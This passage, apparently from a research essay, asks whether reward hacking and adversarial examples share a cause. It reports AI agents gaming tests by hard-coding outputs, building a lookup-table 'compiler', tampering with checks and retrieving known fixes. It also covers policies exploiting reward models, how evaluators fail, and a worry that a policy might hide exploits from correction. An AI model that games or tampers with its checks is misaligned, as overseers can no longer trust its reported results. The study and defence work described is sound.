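Defences against small edits protected well against other small edits but less well against inserted sentences. Tamber and colleagues also tested rerankers, which sort search results, and found that training them on simple errors made inserted sentences more effective as attacks. Even within one network, vulnerability can therefore differ from one kind of attack to another, so the question of whether reward hacking has the same cause as "adversarial examples" may be too broad.

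Combining every defence except paraphrasing protected reward models best overall, but attacks still often succeeded. Gradient-guided swaps succeeded 64.7% of the time, down from 95.3%, and needed nearly three times as many steps on average. Plausible word swaps succeeded 97% of the time, down from 99.3%. These rates are high partly because the attacker could make up to 512 rounds of edits.

Tamber and colleagues call the policy in RLHF an "adaptive adversary" and tested whether the combined defence would work against it. They trained one chat model against an ordinary reward model and another against the hardened one, then had a third language model compare their answers.

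| Weight of the KL penalty | Hardened reward model wins | Ties | Ordinary reward model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% |
| 0.02 | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% |

The average difference in the judge's scores was statistically significant at both settings. The policy trained against the hardened reward model performed better while staying closer to its starting point, as one would expect if less of its training had gone into learning exploits.

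The effect is small, however, and its pattern doesn't quite fit that explanation. If the hardened reward model helps by resisting exploitation, it should help most when the KL penalty is weaker, because the policy then has more freedom to exploit the reward model. But its lead was 3.7 points with the weaker penalty and 6.2 with the stronger one. Reward models with a stronger version of the defence showed the same pattern. With so few runs, this may be chance.

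Only the combined defence was used in RLHF, so we can't tell whether training on inserted sentences, training on token swaps, or both helped. We also can't tell from a judge's overall preference whether the policy padded less or flattered less.

### An auditor for the reward model

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured specific hacks in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. Their method leaves the reward model unchanged and trains a second network, the *auditor*, to recognise answers that exploit it. The auditor reads the reward model's internal activity instead of its final score.

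In the first stage, a "hacker" policy earns reward for high scores and for getting past the auditor, while the auditor trains on the hacker's latest answers. A high score doesn't prove that an answer is a hack. The method therefore looks for answers that beat the human-preferred answer but differ from the rejected one in an unusual way, compared with how the preferred answer differs from it. In the second stage, a new policy trains on the product

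$$r(x) \cdot A(x)^\gamma$$

where $A(x)$ is the auditor's estimate of the probability that answer $x$ is genuine and $\gamma$ is 2 or 3. With $\gamma = 2$, an answer that scores 10 keeps 8.1 points if the auditor is 90% confident in it and 0.4 if it is 20% confident.

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Flattery measures how often the policy failed to stand by correct answers when the user disagreed. Test gaming measures how often it exploited the tests for its code, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs.

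| Training | Flattery | Answer length (tokens) | Test gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| With a KL penalty | 53.8% | 261 | 43.7% |
| Ensemble | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% |
| Bukharin and colleagues' adversarial training | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

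Adversarial training on attacks reduced all three hacks, including flattery and padding. These reductions are better evidence for a shared remedy than an overall preference would be. But an ordinary ensemble reduced the hacks almost as much, and a KL penalty achieved more than half the reduction. Beigi and colleagues argue that searching for disagreement between reward models misses biases that both models learned from the same data. Training on a hacker's answers, which didn't depend on disagreement, worked better.

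The auditor did best, perhaps because it had information the reward model lacked. Its examples of genuine answers were ones that people had preferred and that had also passed a task-specific check. For flattery, such a check can correct for raters sometimes preferring to be told they are right. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that faults in the human preferences themselves may need other remedies.

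Reward hacks also differ from one another. An auditor trained on flattery was good at detecting padding, and vice versa, with scores of 0.75 to 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores were only 0.55 to 0.62 when an auditor was trained on flattery or padding and tested on test gaming, or the reverse. Flattery and padding seem to leave similar traces inside a reward model, while test gaming seems to leave a different one.

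### Planning for the worst true objective

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) also introduced an adversary, but theirs chooses the true reward. Following Laidlaw and colleagues, they assumed that the proxy has a known correlation $r$ with the true reward under a base policy. Many possible true rewards meet that condition, and the policy is trained to do as well as possible under the worst of them.

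A short argument gives the worst case. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy, and call them $P$ for the proxy and $T$ for the true reward. Then

$$T = rP + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,N$$

where $N$ stands for everything in the true reward that the proxy misses. It is uncorrelated with $P$ and has a standard deviation of 1. Suppose training raises the average of $P$ by $g$ and moves the policy by a chi-squared divergence of $\chi^2$. Raising the proxy accounts for $g^2$ of that movement. In the worst case, all the rest of it lowers $N$, which can fall by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$. The true gain is therefore at least

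$$r g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

With $r = 0.9$, a proxy gain of 2 and $\chi^2 = 5$, the guaranteed true gain is 1.36, compared with 1.14 from Laidlaw and colleagues' formula. If the same proxy gain requires $\chi^2 = 100$, true reward could fall by as much as 2.47.

In tests that included RLHF, policies trained for the worst case did better in that case than policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty. In RLHF, they also did better in the worst case than a policy trained with an ensemble, which improved the true reward only slightly. This measure favours a method that optimises it directly. Worst-case training also needs a value for $r$, which developers can only estimate.

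This remedy has the same mathematical form as adversarial training, in which one side maximises a score while the other minimises it. But like the sharpness defence for image generators, it changes only how the policy is trained, so the reward model remains as easy to fool as before.

### How much a shared remedy proves

Hardening a reward model against attacks has delayed or reduced reward hacking in several experiments, so the two problems share a remedy to some extent. These results are weaker evidence that the problems share a cause, because hardening could reduce reward hacking for another reason.

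One possible explanation is that the reward model may have learned to mark down unfamiliar answers in general. In every one of Bukharin and colleagues' training pairs, the preferred answer comes from the starting policy and the rejected one is unlike anything that policy usually writes. Marking down unfamiliar answers would keep the policy near its starting point, much as a KL penalty does, and any hack that required a large change would earn less reward, whatever its cause. This would also explain why flattery decreased, since the starting policy flattered much less than the one trained with ordinary RLHF. It also fits the success of training on mismatched answers, which the starting policy would rarely give.

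How strongly the result supports a shared cause depends on how likely it would be without one. Suppose hardening the reward model had a 90% chance of reducing reward hacking if the causes were the same and a 60% chance if they were different. Observing the reduction would then multiply the odds of a shared cause by only 1.5. The second probability can't be very low, because many unrelated measures also reduce reward hacking.

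If a defence against one attack fails against another, that is also weak evidence that the two exploit different mechanisms. Training on shifted token numbers gave reward models no protection against inserted sentences, even though both attacks target the same network's scores. Among reward hacks, HARVE's edit to the reward head likewise corrected some flaws but slightly worsened others in some models.

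A better test would use the reward models that Tamber and colleagues trained with each defence separately, at several strengths. Someone could train a policy against each one with the same KL penalty, and record when the gold reward peaks and how much padding and flattery the policy produces. If attacks and reward hacking share a cause, the gold reward should peak later for the reward models that best resist attack, even among those that keep the policy equally close to its starting point. If the peak instead depends only on how far each reward model lets the policy move, adversarial training is acting as another form of KL penalty.

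## Which reward hacks involve no fooled model?

Making a reward model harder to fool can help only where a model supplies the reward. Many rewards come from exact programs instead, such as a game's points counter or a set of software tests, and AI systems hack those too. These cases are the best evidence that reward hacking and adversarial examples are separate phenomena, because they involve no learned reward model that an input could fool.

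### Points that the game counted correctly

The boat-racing agent that went in circles was playing CoastRunners, a game that gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent kept hitting the same three targets in a lagoon each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20% more than human players.

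The game counted the points correctly. According to DeepMind (2020), the points for hitting targets made going in circles the optimal policy. A more accurate counter would therefore not change the agent's behavior, whereas the panda attack would stop working on a classifier that always agreed with people.

Designers often add points of this kind to guide an agent towards a distant goal. This is safe if the agent loses as many points for going back as it gains for progress, so that going in a circle earns nothing. Targets that reappear break that rule. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows how small the mistake can be. In its main example, reaching the final goal brings a large reward followed by a very long wait. If a proxy also gives a small reward for an intermediate goal, the agent does best by staying there, because small, steady rewards add up to more than a large one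 it can rarely collect.

The boat's reward hack did not depend on adversarial examples, which OpenAI's post mentions only as a further danger. If a neural network inferred the reward from many similar games, adversarial examples in the network could create "unnatural" regions of high reward that match no sensible goal.

### Tests that pass without a solution

A coding agent's reward usually comes from a test suite, a set of checks that run the agent's code and compare its results with the correct ones. Hacking is common here. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces figures from a June 2025 report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. On one task, the rate of reward hacking was 80% both with and without "Please do not cheat" added to the prompt, and 95% when the prompt asked the agent to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. Every rate in the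 table is a multiple of 5%, so METR may have made as few as 20 attempts per prompt, and the differences could be chance. In early 2026, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, which asks agents to recreate a program without seeing its source code.

Some agents write code that works only on the tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, each with two test suites. The agents could run the visible tests, which checked features one at a time, but not the hidden tests, which checked the same features in combination. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line lookup table of memorised test inputs. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden pass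 rates grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues count any gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. An agent that honestly builds each feature but fails to make them work together will also do better on the visible tests than on the hidden ones. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if lack of skill caused some of the gap. The lookup table is much clearer evidence of reward hacking.

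Other agents interfere with the testing itself. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, compared an ordinary test program, which a submission could manipulate, with a strict one that ran the solution in isolation. They trained four open models on the ordinary program's results, with prompts that described the possible exploits. The pass rate on the ordinary program rose for all four, while the pass rate on the strict one stayed near zero. Prompts that prohibited the exploits delayed and reduced the hacking but did not prevent it.

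Agents also look for an existing answer. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 hard tasks from large open-source projects, after removing every copy of the known fixes. Nearly every model searched for a fix anyway, and at least one did so on 18 of the 20 tasks. The searches clustered on the hardest problems. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) likewise found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to complete them.

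Claude Opus 4.8 made no such attempt in Gui's experiment. But the software company Cursor had another model review 731 of Opus's runs on SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real software problems, and the reviewer judged that Opus had retrieved a known fix in 63% of the successful ones. The two results may differ because Gui had sealed the environment.

Nothing about a retrieved fix resembles an adversarial example, because the fix is correct and the tests should pass it. Whether it counts as a hack depends on the true objective. A company that wants working software has got it, but a researcher testing whether the model can solve new problems has learned very little.

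### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, defined the general condition without reference to how a reward is computed. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average proxy reward of a policy $\pi$, and $J_2(\pi)$ its average true reward. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

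In words, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are *unhackable*.

In one example, a robot cleans a house. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each, but the proxy reward counts only the attic.

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 2 |

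The two policies rank in opposite orders under the proxy and the owner's preferences, so the rewards are hackable. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot can only clean a room or leave it, with nothing in between. Neglecting the kitchen then loses at most 1 point, no more than the robot gains from another rewarded room.

That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, which earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. On average, it earns a proxy reward of 0.9 but a true reward of 1.9, so the two rewards again rank the policies differently.

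Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens for almost every pair of rewards. Their theorem assumes an environment with finitely many situations and actions, and a set of policies that contains an *open set*. This means the set includes some policy and all policies with sufficiently similar action probabilities. If two rewards are unhackable on such a set, either they rank all its policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score.

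In Karwowski and colleagues' account, each average reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation. If those frequencies can change slightly in every direction, and the two rewards increase fastest in different directions, some change raises one reward and lowers the other.

The problem remains if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, because the set of those policies also contains an open set. It also remains if we consider only policies that are almost deterministic. But if the list of policies is finite, there is always a proxy that is unhackable without being useless or equivalent to the true reward.

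Hackability is a weak condition, however. The definition counts a pair of policies even if training would never move from one to the other, and even if the differences are too small to matter. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked. The theorem shows that imperfect proxies are rarely safe under every possible search, but not how often an actual search causes harm.

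Coding agents provide a real example of a proxy ranking two policies wrongly. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) gave agents from six frontier models coding problems with faulty tests and told them not to special-case the tests' inputs. An agent that solved the problem correctly failed the faulty test, while one that wrote special code to match the test could pass without a correct solution.

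The definition applies to measures with or without a neural network. A pair of inputs can show the same reversal as a pair of policies. The altered panda gets a "gibbon" score of 99.3%, which is probably higher than the network gives some real but blurry gibbons. The boat's points, a test suite and an image classifier are therefore all hackable. But almost any imperfect measure is hackable, so we can't use hackability to tell whether these three fail for the same reason.

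### Leaving out part of the goal

A hackable proxy can lead to harm, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) asks when it is certain to. In the paper's model, people care about several qualities of the world, and the proxy includes only some of them. More of any quality is better, but resources are limited, so the qualities can't all increase together.

One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its owners care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The true value is the sum of all four, but the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The table follows one possible course of optimisation from an invented starting point, assuming that none of the four can fall below zero.

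| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.5 | 2.8 | 13 | 18.6 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The true value rises at first, because the site had neglected revenue and engagement, but then falls below its starting level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if optimisation converges, every quality the proxy omits ends at its minimum. If diversity were still above its minimum, optimisation would not have finished, because the system could still raise the proxy by reducing diversity a little and using the freed resources to increase revenue.

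Reaching that minimum isn't always a disaster, so they added a condition called *compactness*. For any level of true value, consider all the feasible states that are at least that good, ignoring the minimums. Compactness requires this set to be closed and bounded, which roughly means that no quality can rise or fall forever without making the state infeasible or worse than the chosen level. If the condition holds, optimising the proxy eventually brings the true value down to any chosen level or lower, provided that an omitted quality can fall far enough.

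In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the harm depends on how far the omitted quality can fall. In one of Neth's examples, the true value is $x + y$, the proxy is $x$, neither can be negative, and resources limit $2^x + 2^y$ to 20. Optimisation ends with $y = 0$ and $x$ at about 4.25. This is worse than a starting point of $x = y = 3$, where the true value is 6, but better than one of $x = y = 2$, where it is 4, even though compactness holds in both cases.

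The condition is too strong because it excludes any measure of value with a lowest possible level. With such a measure, every feasible state is at least as good as that lowest level, and without the minimums the feasible states extend without limit in some directions. Yet optimising a proxy can clearly do harm even when the harm has a limit.

Neth instead proposes a condition called *actual balance*. It requires that some quality omitted from the proxy is currently above its minimum and matters so much that every achievable state without it is worse than the present one. The website meets this condition. With no diversity, the best achievable true value is about 17.3, slightly below the starting 17.6. Optimising the proxy must therefore leave the site worse off in the end, though the result doesn't establish how soon.

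In all of these examples, the proxy measures its chosen qualities perfectly. Revenue and engagement really do increase. With the attacked panda, however, the "gibbon" score rises even though the image still shows a panda.

Hand-written rewards can also be flawed in ways other than omission. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) describes nine flawed proxies for simulated environments. Some gave the right qualities the wrong weights, others used the wrong quantity to represent a concept, and others measured the right quantity in only part of the environment. According to Skalse and colleagues, training led to reward hacking with five of the nine.

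### Four levels of hacking

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* sorts hacks into four levels by what the policy exploits. Explaining hacks as adversarial examples works much better for some levels than for others.

| Level | Example | Does an adversarial-example account fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Surface features | Padding and flattery | Partly: a learned score is too high, but for a visible reason |
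| Representation | Invented reasoning with a correct final answer | No, if the checker reads only the answer |
| Evaluator | A judge that accepts the single word "Solution" | Yes |
| Environment | Rewriting the tests or hiding errors | Usually not |

The hacks of learned reward models in earlier experiments belong to the surface and evaluator levels. Hacking a program that checks only the final answer belongs to the representation level, because the program grades that answer correctly but leaves out the reasoning, much as the website's diversity was left out. If a learned judge read the reasoning and accepted it, the hack would be at the evaluator level.

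Some hacks at the environment level fool the evaluator, and others may not. An agent that rewrites a test changes what the evaluator measures, but the evaluator may still measure it correctly. The survey also puts camera tricks at this level. In a well-known case, a robot hand hovered between the camera and an object so that the hand appeared to be grasping the object. The image misled the judge, which makes this close to an adversarial example, except that the robot moved its hand instead of changing pixels.

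Evidence is mixed for the survey's description of the levels as an escalation that comes with greater capability. Hu and colleagues got models with only 7 to 14 billion parameters to manipulate tests, after teaching them facts about the testing software. Rogero reports mixed results on whether more capable models hack more often. A hack's level is better evidence of where the weakness is than of how capable the policy was.

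### Adversarial examples with no training on a proxy

A model can also be fooled without any reward hacking. In the panda attack, GoogLeNet's developers weren't using its score to train another system. The attacker can also be an outsider, since Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues succeeded using only queries.

Adversarial examples don't depend on the system having been trained to optimise a proxy, although GoogLeNet was, the proxy being its loss on labelled pictures. Suppose an engineer writes a spam filter by hand, giving each suspicious word a positive weight and each ordinary word a small negative one. The filter blocks a message if the total is above zero. A spammer can get an advertisement through by adding enough ordinary words. The filter was never trained, yet the message is an adversarial example, an input chosen to make the filter give a wrong answer. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument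 about many small effects adding up applies directly to such a filter.

Like a reward hacker, the spammer searches for a better score on an imperfect measure. But no system here behaves worse because its developers reward it for that score. Protecting the filter would be ordinary security work, and even if it succeeded, it would not stop the boat from going in circles.

### Is a bad program that passes an adversarial example?

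Defenders of a single mechanism can reply that a test suite is also a classifier, since it takes a program and labels it "pass" or "fail". A bad program that passes is a mislabeled input that an agent found by searching. On this view, the lookup-table compiler is an adversarial example for its test suite.

The description is accurate, but it helps only if facts about adversarial examples then carry over to test suites. Most don't:

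- **Small changes.** An attacked picture is nearly identical to one that the classifier labels correctly. The lookup table looks nothing like a working compiler.
- **Internal causes.** Non-robust features and superposition are properties of trained networks. A test suite has neither, and anyone can read its code to see which inputs it never checks.
- **Transfer.** Attacks on pictures carry over between networks that share weaknesses. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, hacks spread because one agent copied another's code. After seeing ten passing submissions from an agent trained to hack, Claude Opus 4.7 produced a confirmed hack in about 85% of its own, and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%.

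Adding a test that the lookup table fails is roughly like adding an attacked picture to a classifier's training set, as adversarial training does. But programmers already write tests for newly discovered bugs without any theory of adversarial examples. The two remedies also differ in effectiveness, because a strict checker can block a known method of manipulation completely, whereas adversarial training usually leaves a network partly vulnerable.

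The reply also needs a broader definition of "adversarial example" to cover the other cases. Including the boat means treating the points counter as a judge of good racing, though it only counts points. Including tampering means treating the whole computer as the input. Under a definition that broad, anything that scores well without being good is an adversarial example, including a pupil drilled for an exam. Reward hacking would then involve adversarial examples by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise.

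A more useful test is to imagine an evaluator that follows its own rule perfectly, and ask whether the hack would survive.

| Case | The evaluator's rule | Would the hack survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked panda | Give the label a person would give | No |
| Tampering with tests | Run the tests and report the results | No |
| Padding | Predict which answer raters prefer | Only as far as raters like padding |
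| Lookup-table compiler | Run these particular tests | Yes |
| Circling boat | Count the targets hit | Yes |

Tampering, like the panda, can be addressed by making the existing evaluator more robust, although its cause is a gap in ordinary software that engineers can close without retraining anything. A more robust evaluator would not fix the boat or the lookup table, which need a different rule, such as points for finishing the race or tests that the agent can't see in advance.

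## Must the evaluator that trains an AI withstand adversarial search?

Researchers have studied adversarial examples for more than a decade and still have no reliable way to make neural networks resist them. If policies exploit reward models the way attackers exploit classifiers, developers may not be able to align an AI system with a learned evaluator until someone solves that problem. Alignment researchers disagree about whether this follows.

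### The case for robust evaluators

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, argue that it does. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Developers can't write down the true objective, so they use a trained network as the proxy.
2. The network overrates some bad behaviour.
3. A system that training pushes towards high scores has an incentive to find and exploit those errors, much as an attacker looks for adversarial examples.
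4. The network must therefore withstand the system that optimises against it.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making learned reward functions adversarially robust and testing them regularly for loopholes. They use "robust" broadly. Most research on adversarial examples considers tiny changes to an input, but they point out that malicious software can get past a detector without resembling a harmless program. A reward model that withstands small edits but gives higher scores to padded answers would not meet their standard.

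The third step is the weakest, because a policy can have an incentive to exploit an error without being able to reach it. Training can't reinforce an answer that the policy never gives, and a KL penalty outweighs the extra reward from some exploits. The conclusion therefore holds only for errors that the policy's training can find.

*AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems*, a 2023 essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, extends the argument beyond reward models. Most plans for aligning a powerful AI system rely on other AI systems, which the essay calls helpers, to train or check it. The essay rates the danger for several kinds of helper by whether the main system could exploit the helper and would have an incentive to.

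| Role of the helper | Ability to exploit it | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, as in RLHF | Medium | High | High |
| AI assistance for people judging difficult work | Medium | High | High |
| Source of examples to imitate | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitator that can consult copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Testing or inspection tool | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

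The ratings are subjective, but the reasons for them are clear. A system that learns by copying examples isn't rewarded for fooling anyone, although its abilities level off at about those of the people it copies. A testing tool that isn't used in training also seems safe, unless developers adjust the training after each failed test and try again. Repeating this process selects for systems that pass, whether or not they are any better.

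Researchers at FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that adversarial robustness would be solved before AI transforms the world, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it never would be. They counted the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if smaller errors remained. They were more hopeful about alignment methods that would work even with vulnerable helpers.

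### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

Helpers might become robust without special effort as they become more capable. The board game Go is a good test of this because programs already play it far better than people do and train by competing against an opponent. Players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group of enemy stones by surrounding it.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. They trained a second network, the adversary, by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its replies, but had no access to the network's weights or gradient.

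The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented this and trained another adversary. The new adversary got KataGo to form a large loop of stones, then captured the loop. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo with enough search to be superhuman, and 72% when KataGo used 10 million search steps per move.

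Both adversaries lose to amateur players, so they beat KataGo by exploiting its errors rather than by playing well. The loop attack also works on other leading Go programs, and a human expert can learn to use it.

Robustness research since then has made the attacks harder but has not ended them. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first came from KataGo's developers, who had added loop positions to its training games. For the second, Tseng's team ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, in case the old design was the cause of the weakness. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

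| Defence | New attack | KataGo-style search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on loop positions | Larger loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| Practice on loop positions | Making the program give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
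| Vision transformer | Loop | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. The separately trained attacker, for example, won only 4% of games when the defender used 4,096 search steps. But that attacker needed less than 5% of the defender's training compute, and most of the successful attacks were variations on the loop. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, since a program that faces only copies of itself may never need to learn how loops work.

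These results support the claim that reinforcement learning can find serious errors in a highly capable network without using its gradient. They are weaker evidence about RLHF. The first adversaries began with random weights and were not penalized for strange play, whereas a chatbot's policy starts out producing ordinary text and is usually penalized for departing from it. The adversaries could also predict KataGo's replies during a game, while a policy in RLHF only receives scores for finished answers.

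### Are larger models harder to fool?

KataGo shows that skill doesn't guarantee robustness, but larger models might still be more robust on average. *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (Gleave, 2024) reports tests of this on language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Each model learned to sort text into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email, and an attacker then appended tokens to the text to change the model's answer.

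On the spam task, attacks succeeded about 90% of the time against the smallest models and about 10% against the largest, which were nearly a thousand times bigger. On some other tasks, size helped little. Adversarial training was a much more efficient defence. Doubling the compute used for it roughly doubled the compute an attacker needed for the same success rate, although the defender still needed orders of magnitude more compute than the attacker.

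Adversarial training also generalised better in larger models. When the attacker inserted the tokens in the middle of the text instead of at the end, training on the original attack still protected the larger models fairly well but did little for the smaller ones.

If the same relationship held for reward models, a developer who used ten times as much compute to optimise a policy would need about ten times as much adversarial training for the reward model. A larger reward model would therefore not be enough if policies and their training runs grew at the same rate, because its robustness would have to improve faster than the search for errors.

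More recent results don't show a dependable benefit from size. In 2025, Zhao, Liu and colleagues found that an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters, used as a judge, accepted empty phrases as correct answers far less often than one with 72 billion. The same year, Bukharin and colleagues fooled reward models including one with 340 billion parameters. Newer models aren't always more robust either. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that attempts to elicit harmful answers succeeded most often against Fable 5.1, less often against Opus 4.8 and least often against Fable 5.

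None of these recent comparisons isolates the effect of size, because the models also differ in their training. But they show that using a large or recent model does not guarantee a robust evaluator.

### Does weak robustness only cost more labels?

Some alignment researchers accept that reward models are exploitable but think this does little harm in *online* RLHF, in which developers keep collecting human comparisons as the policy changes. Their argument has four steps:

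1. Developers release the policy and not the reward model, so an error in the reward model matters only if it affects the policy.
2. When the policy exploits an error, the exploit appears in the answers that human raters see.
3. The raters mark those answers down, and the developers use the new comparisons to correct the reward model.
4. The policy then stops earning reward for the exploit and gives it up.

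On this view, a reward model only has to be accurate for answers close to those the policy currently gives, not for every possible input. A less robust reward model just needs more human labels. Supporters add that RLHF already works with an affordable number of labels, and that larger models seem to need fewer.

Critics answer that the number could become enormous. Suppose exploits are combinations of 20 stylistic habits, each of which an answer may or may not have. If the reward model learns from each correction that one habit is bad wherever it occurs, raters need to make about 20 corrections. If each correction fixes only the exact combination raters saw, they need to make about a million.

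KataGo's history suggests that the second case is a real possibility. After people understood the loop attack and added examples of it to the program's training, KataGo beat the original adversary. But new adversaries won with loops of other shapes, so the correction did not generalise as it would have for a person.

But in RLHF, unlike in Go, developers can respond after the adversary has finished training. An outside attacker can study a finished Go program and train against it for as long as necessary, whereas RLHF developers can examine the final policy before releasing it and return to an earlier version if it has found a new exploit. Tseng and colleagues' Go defenders usually beat the particular adversary they had trained against more than 95% of the time, and struggled only against new ones. If the reward model's only opponent is a policy that developers can inspect and roll back,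 limited robustness may be enough.

Developers could also routinely train the policy for a while, have people judge its answers, correct the reward model, and then retrain the policy from a point before it found the exploit. The final policy would never have been rewarded for that exploit. Some researchers think this matters because a policy that has learned to exploit its evaluator might respond to correction by hiding the habit instead of losing it. Others see no reason for a short period of odd rewards to have such lasting effects. Measuring how much this routine slows training would show how serious a problem weak robustness is in practice.

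The past success of RLHF may also be a poor guide to harder tasks. Current training may need few labels because it mostly brings out skills the model has already learned from text. Teaching a model to outperform every person at a task could take far more training, and the model might find new exploits faster than people could label them.

The reply depends most on people seeing the exploit, which is its second step, and on their recognising it. An exploit that appears on only one type of prompt is easy to miss. If that type makes up one prompt in 10,000 and raters judge answers to 1,000 prompts, they have only about a 10% chance of seeing the exploit even once.

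Other exploits fool the raters directly. The robot hand that seemed to grasp an object misled the people judging it, and some raters like flattery. Collecting more labels in these cases reinforces the error. Supporters of the reply acknowledge this and agree that online RLHF requires raters who are not fooled by the misleading outputs the policy finds, whether or not the reward model is fooled by them.

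For work that is too complex for people to judge, such as a very large program, developers plan to give the raters AI assistance. But the assistants are also learned systems with errors, so the original problem returns. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* notes that such assistance can't protect against an answer that fools both the people and their assistants. One possible compromise is an evaluator that passes suspicious inputs on for closer examination instead of judging them. This might be easier to build than an evaluator that is always right, but it still has to recognise inputs designed to look normal.

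### Agents that don't aim for a high score

Since 2022, alignment researchers have also debated whether the problem lies in the agent's design rather than the evaluator's weakness. Suppose an AI system proposes plans for making diamonds, and an evaluator predicts how many diamonds each plan would produce. If the system's only aim is a high prediction, a plan that fools the evaluator is as good as one that makes diamonds.

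The argument's next premise is that for any evaluator people could realistically build, some plan will fool it. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10 billion plans of ten steps, and even a panel of thoughtful people would make a large mistake about some of them. A cleverer evaluator would still have to be right about every plan the system could find, because the system's aim would be the same.

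The proposed alternative is an agent that aims to produce diamonds rather than high evaluations. It would still predict the results of its plans and choose one that looked good. But a plan that looked good only because the agent's predictions were wrong would produce no diamonds, so the agent would have a reason to avoid such plans. Similarly, a pupil who wants to understand a subject, and not just get good marks, has no reason to study the examiner's blind spots.

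The argument concerns what an agent aims for after training. Reward changes a network's weights, and the resulting agent may or may not aim for reward. This focus on aims limits how much the argument can explain about reward hacking. A policy can pad its answers without aiming for a high score, because the training algorithm would have reinforced padding anyway. Developers who want an agent with better aims still have to avoid rewarding the wrong behaviour during training.

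Critics start from that point in their main objection, which is that the error has moved from the evaluator into the agent's values. To teach an agent to value diamonds, developers have to reward it for getting them, so they need some way of judging whether it did. If they mistakenly reward it for producing pictures of diamonds, or any clear stone, it may learn to value those instead. It could then fill warehouses with quartz without fooling itself, and the outcome would score well by its own standards but badly by its developers'.

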